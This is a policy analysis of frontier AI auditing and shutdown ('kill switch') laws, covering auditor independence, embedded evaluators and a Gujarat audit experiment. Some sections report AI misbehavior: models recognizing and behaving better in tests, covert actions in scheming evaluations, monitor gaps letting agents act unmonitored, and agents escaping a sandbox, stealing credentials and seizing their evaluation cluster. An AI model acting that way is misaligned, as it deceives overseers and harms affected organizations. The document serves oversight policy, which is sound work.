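An auditor who can only use a model as a customer does will miss a great deal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes this "black-box" access from "white-box" access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. White-box access helps the auditor find abilities that are normally hidden or blocked by the model's refusals. Auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, the paper's term for access to information such as the training data, documentation and internal test results.

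The FRONTIER Act gives auditors and verification organizations access to the records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for their work. But for a compliance audit, a developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes may struggle to compare hundreds of test records or defend a finding later. The bill handles safety assessments better, because it requires security rules for verification organizations to be narrowly tailored and requires the organizations' reports to describe any material limits on access. Drafters should apply both requirements to every audit.

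Auditors with good access can still differ in how thoroughly they investigate. Accountants distinguish between limited assurance, where they report that nothing they saw suggests a claim is wrong, and reasonable assurance, where they have tested enough to affirm that it is right. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed those for other kinds of work, and AI auditors have no comparable standards for frontier safety. Two auditors could therefore sign similar statements after very different amounts of investigation.

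*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how audits differ. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best outside testing that companies already allow. At higher levels, the auditor examines more confidential information and relies less on the company's own account. At level 4, the auditor would verify claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tried to deceive it. Governments might need that much certainty before relying on an audit to enforce an international treaty.

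The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels depend partly on technology and methods that do not exist yet, so developers could not yet comply with a law that required level 4. Brundage leads an organization that promotes AI auditing, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about it, but the levels would be useful even to a skeptic. A statute could require auditors to state the level in every report, so readers would not mistake a few weeks of testing for a full investigation.

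### Who reads the report

Under the Illinois act, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, as it does with a safety framework. It must keep the report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

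A clause removed from SB 53 would have required the auditor to send a fair summary of the outcome directly to the Attorney General, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for an auditor who broke the rules. The state would have received a more independent account than Illinois will. The public would have seen at most anonymized information in a yearly state report, so customers and researchers would have been unable to tell which company had failed.

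The FRONTIER Act's safety assessments combine the advantages of both approaches. The verification organization sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold or edit it first. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, and federal or participating state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they consider too broad. The bill's rule for compliance audits is weaker because only the Under Secretary receives the full report, while the Attorney General, who would enforce the law in court, has a right only to the redacted version.

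Anthropic's policy proposal from June 2026 would let evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report. An evaluator would say whether it disagreed with the main conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate, which would give the public an informed opinion on material it cannot see. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information, but the developer could not otherwise stop it from criticizing the report or the company's conduct.

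### One claim examined in two ways

Suppose Meridian writes in its framework, "We test every model for biological misuse before release." The test has 200 questions about making dangerous pathogens, and Meridian promises extra safeguards for any model that answers at least 80% correctly. Its newest model answered 62% correctly, so Meridian released it without the extra safeguards.

A compliance auditor would first ask for the versions of the framework that applied during the year and the records of every release. It should compile its own list of models from the release records, because a list prepared by Meridian might omit a model the company forgot to test. For each model, the auditor would compare the test and release dates and check that Meridian tested the version it released. The auditor would also interview the staff who ran the tests and recalculate some of the scores.

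Suppose the auditor finds that Meridian released four models and tested three of them. Meridian says the fourth was a small upgrade and did not count as a new model. The auditor could report substantial compliance with one deviation, and recommend that Meridian define when an upgrade needs a new test. Under the clause removed from SB 53, the auditor could also list "every model" as too unclear to audit. The newest model would pass because Meridian tested it on time and it scored below 80%.

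A safety assessor would ask whether the test could detect a dangerous model. It would request the questions, the reasons for the 80% threshold, the model's full answers and a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse requests. Biologists would check whether the questions covered the difficult steps in making a weapon. The assessor would also search the training data for the test questions, since a model that has memorized the answers may look more capable than it is.

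The full answers show that the model refused 50 questions, which Meridian counted as wrong. The assessor puts those questions to the version without refusals, which answers 44 correctly. Adding these to the original 124 gives 168 correct answers out of 200, or 84%. The model therefore has enough knowledge to cross Meridian's threshold, and a user who got around the refusals might be able to obtain that knowledge.

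The assessor would next try to get around the refusals in the version customers use. If it succeeded easily, it would report that Meridian's safeguards were inadequate and recommend stronger ones. It still would not know how much the model could help a real attacker, because answering written questions is different from growing a pathogen in a laboratory. In a good report, the assessor would explain this uncertainty and what further testing could reduce it.

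Under the FRONTIER Act, Meridian would have 14 days to tell the verification organization how it planned to respond, and the organization would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate. Customers could keep using the model during those three weeks unless Meridian withdrew it or the Secretary of Commerce intervened. In Illinois, an auditor who never learned about the 84% score could still correctly report that Meridian had tested the model as promised.

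## Keeping auditors independent and testing whether audits work

An auditor who finds the 84% score also has to be willing to report it. That is harder if Meridian chose the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The best evidence on how much this arrangement affects what auditors report comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

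Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test different rules. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

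| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

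Textile plants were the most common kind in the sample, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees. Under the old rules, auditors therefore often charged less than the measurements would have cost them, and some were presumably making up the figures.

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, confirmed this. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

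About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants, a modest reduction. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest audits changed what these plants did because the board was known to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings just above the limit.

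Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. The researchers tentatively put the cost at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the gains might fade if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. In 2012 the board approved a reform based on the findings, and it put the reform into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

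### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest as other audits. The audited company hired its own auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, and the Illinois audit law leaves that arrangement in place.

The back-checks are harder to copy for AI. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing whether an AI model helps with biological weapons may choose different questions, get different answers and disagree about what counts as dangerous, so a difference between their reports would not prove that either was dishonest.

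There are also far fewer companies to audit. If five developers each released four models a year, repeating 20% of the audits would give four repeats, spread over several auditors, which is too few to distinguish a careless auditor from an unlucky one. Rechecking 20% of the individual findings in every audit would work better. An official could rescore saved answers, confirm from the logs when a test took place, or interview the same engineer again. This suits compliance audits best, because their findings are mostly facts that someone else can check.

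Yearly random assignment would also be wasteful if an auditor needed months to understand a developer's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. They also say auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but they think recent American history shows that this does not keep reports reliable without a regulator.

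### Audits that already cover algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows that an audit requirement can achieve little. An employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor mainly compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

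For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. So when documents are missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

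The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) rechecked the regulator's work. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, and received two in two years. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they seldom know they have reason to complain. A frontier AI law that relied on complaints would have the same problem with harms that nobody outside the company can see.

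The European Union's Digital Services Act has stricter rules. It makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for a yearly independent audit, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform other services related to what is being audited in the year before or after the audit, or audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses the auditor. Many of the duties, such as reducing "systemic risks", also have no numerical limit, and the European Commission's audit rules require the platform to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance.

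The effect of these audits is hard to measure because every platform of that size must have one, which leaves no comparison group. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation the Commission had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed. Lawmakers should not expect paid auditors to replace a regulator that does its own investigations.

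### Who evaluates frontier models

Government institutes in the United States and Britain and a handful of small research organizations do most of the outside testing of frontier models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed both institutes and three private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model.

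Testers have often had very little time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing an April 2025 Financial Times report, said OpenAI gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models.

After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

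In a separate, deeper pilot that summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI escorted them on site and did not let their work devices leave the premises. In three weeks they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organizations have not verified this. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. They had agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own.

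These results are a good argument for giving auditors access, because two people found in three weeks what OpenAI's staff had missed. But OpenAI had a large part in setting the terms on which the results were made public.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that AI developers will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan says she has heard the same from others. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what evaluators avoid saying so that developers will let them back in.

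Saurous's testimony is especially informative because METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If METR feels pressure without being paid, fees are only part of the problem, because a developer can also reward friendly evaluators with access and refuse it to blunt ones.

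### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months instead of testing a model from outside. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic named its first evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that a team led by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, speak to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded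 evaluators may see or how they should report.

Accenture does not look independent by the standard that more than 100 AI researchers set out in a letter published on the day its selection was announced. They asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also paying for the work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

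OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the program to its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The table draws on that article and on the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

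| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
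| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that too. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot.

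The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

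The rule on conversations matters because an employee who knows of a hidden problem is probably the person most worried about being seen with an auditor. Three safety researchers said the new structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had recently fired them, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators, and they may resent it, but the published terms support at least part of their complaint.

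OpenAI has bought four narrow safety assessments. Mowshowitz welcomes them but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as a compliance audit would. None of the four would therefore cover a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves differently when it is being tested can mislead even an honest auditor with full access. A factory can cut its emissions temporarily for an inspection only if someone there knows about the visit. An AI model may be able to recognize a test without being told, because tests often contain clues such as an invented company, an oddly convenient temptation or a task with no real user.

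*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and co-authors, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since, so the 2025 figure may well understate what current ones can do. However, a model that can recognize a test when asked directly, as these were, does not necessarily change its behavior during one.

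This could badly distort an audit's results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real jobs, but recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The auditor will see misbehavior in only 2% of tests. If the developer then retrains the model and it learns to recognize 98% of tests, the measured rate will fall tenfold, to 0.2%, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of real jobs.

Researchers have had trouble telling whether a model behaves better or has only become better at recognizing tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Special training reduced their rate in tests of o3 from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned, however, that models were also getting better at recognizing evaluations, which may explain an unknown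 share of the drop.

Auditors can partly avoid this problem by examining records of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. One claim Apollo is to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use. Evidence of this kind exists only inside the company, which is a strong reason for a statute to guarantee auditors access to usage logs as well as the model. The statute could also require every safety assessment to state how the assessor checked whether the model knew it was being tested, and what the assessor found.

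### Choosing among the remedies

The main proposals for keeping auditors independent deal with different pressures.

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a common fund | Pleasing the developer to earn the next fee | The developer may still control access |
| Assignment by the state | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Officials must know who is qualified |
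| Licensing | Auditors without skill or independence | A license means little if nobody checks the work |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | Each new auditor has to learn the systems again |
| Back-checks | False or careless findings | Some findings are hard to reproduce |
| Auditor liability | Reckless approval | Small evaluators may leave or write vaguer reports |

Gujarat's old rules already included two of these remedies. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. Licensing and rotation are therefore poor substitutes for changing who hires and pays the auditor, at least where the regulator rarely checks the reports.

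Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators in a common fund, an idea that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has also endorsed. She compares the present system with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. A fund would not by itself remove the pressure that METR describes, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to give it access.

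State assignment deals with both kinds of pressure if the developer has to admit whoever is assigned. California's November 2026 advisory report recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, but only that it consider having officials assign evaluations. The report also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, rather than the audits. The surcharge would make thorough audits slightly more expensive, which fits poorly with trying to build up the profession.

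One difficulty with assignment is that few organizations may be qualified. If California has three that can test for biological risks and one has worked for Meridian, only two remain for the random draw. Developers also worry that an assessor's staff could take secrets to a rival, and under assignment developers would lose their veto over who assesses them. A law could let a developer object to an assessor on stated grounds, such as recent work for a competitor, and require an official to rule on the objection within days. The official would then draw at random from the remaining organizations. The law could also bar the assessor's staff from joining a competitor for a year, and it could make assignments last two or three years so that the assessor has time to learn the developer's systems.

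Liability is the hardest remedy to get right. Without some protection like the FRONTIER Act's, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could hardly accept the work, since its liability for one disaster would far exceed its assets. But a firm that cannot be sued for any mistake has less reason to be careful. A reasonable compromise is to penalize auditors for conduct they control, such as knowingly making false statements, hiding conflicts of interest or claiming to have run tests they did not run, and to protect them when they honestly miss a danger.

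If a legislature could adopt only two of these measures, the best two would probably be assigning auditors with guaranteed access and back-checking individual findings. The central fund should be a close third, since a developer that pays its assigned auditor can still dispute the bill. The Gujarat experiment tested these measures together, so its results don't establish that two would be enough.

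### Whether to wait for the science

Opponents of mandatory audits have a serious argument that the methods are not ready. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and its recommendations are meant to help standards that are still emerging. Greenblatt admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing. If a law requires audits now, companies may buy whatever audit satisfies the law's wording, as New York's employers can, and the public may take a signed report as proof of safety.

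According to Jefferson Public Radio, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues concluded that organizations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists simply to meet a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Engineers who invited Redwood in to find weaknesses may also speak more frankly than engineers who go through a legally required assessment with a lawyer present.

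Bauer-Kahan responds that voluntary tests can also be done for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Events in 2026 give her some support, since OpenAI limited whom assessors in its voluntary program could meet and what they could examine. Waiting alone is also unlikely to improve the science, because evaluators improve their methods by working on real systems, and developers decide who gets access to them.

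The objection is much stronger against some duties than others. A compliance audit needs no new science, so a legislature could require one now. It could also require safety assessments and let assessors report that they could not reach a conclusion. But it should wait to set a legal pass mark for how likely a model is to deceive people until auditors can show that their tests work even when a model recognizes them.

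## Specifying what must be able to shut down

A law that requires developers to be able to shut down a model must specify what has to stop. A developer usually runs thousands of copies of a frontier model at once, some of them in other companies' data centers, so stopping the model may take several actions. For this reason, *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (Világgazdaság, 2026) calls the term "kill switch" somewhat misleading.

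### What "off" can mean

| What stops | Who controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer, and the owner of any computers it rents | Copies saved earlier in the run, and older models |
| The model on the developer's own servers | The developer | Copies on other companies' computers |
| Customer access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The model itself, for the developer's internal use |
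| Agents already at work | Whoever runs the agent's software, often a customer | Programs the agent has already started |
| Copies on partners' clouds | The cloud company, or a customer with a license to run its own copy | Copies anywhere else |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Whoever issued them | Agents with credentials that nobody knows about |

A training run is the easiest thing to stop, because one company usually controls it and no customer depends on it yet. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, and any of those copies can still be used after the run stops.

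A developer can also cut off its customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. With such a check, it could have kept serving most customers. The department imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

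Agents are harder to stop because an agent combines a model with software that carries out the model's decisions. If the developer stops the model, the agent cannot choose its next step, but any program it has already installed on someone's server will keep running, and its software may be able to switch to another company's model. The customer can stop the software directly, but few customers seem ready to. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

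Copies of a model outside the developer's control cause the most trouble for a shutdown requirement. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which trains it further for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The license limits what the firm may build, but it gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or the machines. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organizations and creates new credentials for itself. The developer's off switch has no effect on this agent, and nobody has a complete list of credentials to revoke.

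Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the electricity as the last resort among six responses because it is the least precise and the most expensive. It may not work quickly either, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost grid power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could be running in many more places than could have produced it.

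### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has a copy can change it and pass it on under another name. The developer can take down the download page, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

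A developer that releases a model's weights can ask people to stop running the model, but it can't dependably force them to. Even if the developer builds a remote off switch into the software it releases with the model, anyone who holds the weights can edit the code to remove the switch or run the weights with different software.

A shutdown duty therefore has no practical effect on released copies, and it could reward a company for releasing them. Openfield, the invented hardware company that gives its model away, has almost nothing it must be able to stop if the law covers only copies that the developer controls. A legislature that worries about this has to act before the release, for example by requiring a safety assessment. The federal AI Kill Switch Act leaves some room to address this, because it tells the Secretary of Homeland Security, when updating the bill's definitions, to consider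 how companies make weights available.

### What each text requires

SB 1047 had the most developed definition of shutdown. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, explains that a "full shutdown" meant stopping "any of" the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives that the developer controls. Derivatives included exact copies as well as modified ones. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they download would not contain a permanent kill switch. A drafter who reuses this definition should replace "any of" with "all of", because a company that could stop training but not its public service might otherwise claim to comply.

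Developers would have needed this capability before they began training, and would have had to write down the conditions for using it. A later text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required them to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", which would have been harder to test than a limit in minutes or hours.

The June version also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The smallest clusters covered could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. This is a useful second control because the operator could stop the run if the developer could not or would not. The requirement did not cover clusters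 that only ran finished models, where most agents work.

California then retreated from requiring the capability. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 make developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement, so a company could have complied by writing that it had no such ability. The signed act does not include even this disclosure among the ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. The closest topic is how the developer responds to critical safety incidents.

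The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would bring the requirement back at the federal level. The U.S. House of Representatives text tells the Department of Homeland Security to require four abilities:

- to stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions;
- to end users' access;
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- to shut the system down.

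The third of these would have helped Anthropic in June if the company could have identified the users concerned. The fourth has no definition. None of the four mentions training, and the bill applies to systems "developed" with more than $100 million of computing, so a company could argue that the bill does not cover a model still in training.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says developers would have to be able to throttle, or slow down, their systems. But under the bill itself, the department only has to consider requiring this. The bill lists throttling among graduated measures, along with disabling a single capability and moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. The binding rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies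 may have to comply before they have any guidance.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would apply to anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States. Kennedy told the Senate that such a model must have a kill switch and that the company would decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt in September to pass the bill quickly. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

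Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to let the people supervising a system halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. This protects people from one bad application in one workplace, but it does not require OpenAI or any other developer to be able to stop every copy of the underlying model. The safe-state requirement is still worth borrowing, because an agent that stops halfway through changing a hospital's records may do more damage than one that finishes or reverses the change.

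California's November 2026 proposal is the most demanding. The governor wants developers to have "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would coordinate these protocols with cloud providers, and the protocols would cover training runs, autonomous agents and access to the systems. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols periodically and check whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state report concedes that models already on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

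### Testing the texts on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials but found no evidence that its public models had been altered, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*.

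No law in force at the time specifically required OpenAI to be able to stop the agents. The table shows what each text would have required, assuming it had been law and both models exceeded its thresholds.

| Text | GPT-5.6 Sol | The unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Able to stop it | Able to stop it |
| SB 53, July 2025 proposal | Say whether it could stop it | Say whether it could stop it |
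| AI Kill Switch Act | Able to stop it | Unclear |
| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy describes it | Able to stop it | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's November proposal | Demonstrate that it could stop it | Probably the same |

SB 1047 does well here because its shutdown duty began before training and did not depend on a release. Kennedy's bill does worse because its duty depends on a sale, and companies often test their most capable models for months before selling them.

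The Kill Switch Act could cover OpenAI's unreleased model. The bill applies to companies that offer systems to others, but it does not limit the shutdown requirement to those systems. Once OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, it must be able to stop "a covered technology", and the definition of that term does not mention release. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that its unreleased model is exempt. The sponsors could settle this by adding the words "including models used only internally".

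The bill's exclusion of testing is narrower than some coverage suggests because it applies only to the definition of a covered incident. It limits what a company must report and when the government may order a stop, but the company must still have the four abilities at all times. OpenAI would still have needed a way to stop GPT-5.6 Sol during the test, but it probably would not have had to report the break-in, and the department could not have ordered it to act. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also concludes that the event that helped inspire the bill might not qualify under it.

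The exclusion arguably doesn't apply to agents inside another company's production systems, because the bill defines red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a "controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI had described the event as an internal evaluation. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by excluding only what happens inside the test environment. An escape would then count as a covered incident as soon as the model reached someone else's computers.

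The incident also shows the limits of a shutdown capability. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible, and a shutdown capability is little use to a company that does not know its agents need stopping. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack, so stopping one of them would not have been enough. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that the agents also took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. If OpenAI's stop command had depended on that cluster, the agents might have been able to block it. Even after a shutdown, the stolen credentials would have kept working until Hugging Face or another issuer revoked them.

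A statute should therefore require the stop mechanism to work from systems the model cannot reach. It should also require the developer to record which agents are running, which credentials they hold, and whom to call at each outside company that may need to act.

### Proving that a shutdown works

The best proof is a drill that times each part of the shutdown. Suppose Meridian, the large developer from the earlier examples, runs 20,000 copies of its model, with 14,000 on its own servers and the rest with two cloud companies. An outside witness chooses the time and gives the signal at 10:00 one morning.

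| Time | What has stopped |
|---|---|
| 10:06 | All copies on Meridian's own servers |
| 10:20 | All copies at the first cloud company |
| 11:45 | All copies at the second, which had to find an engineer |
| 14:00 | All credentials on Meridian's list |
| Next day | Twelve more copies, which a research team had left running on a test machine |
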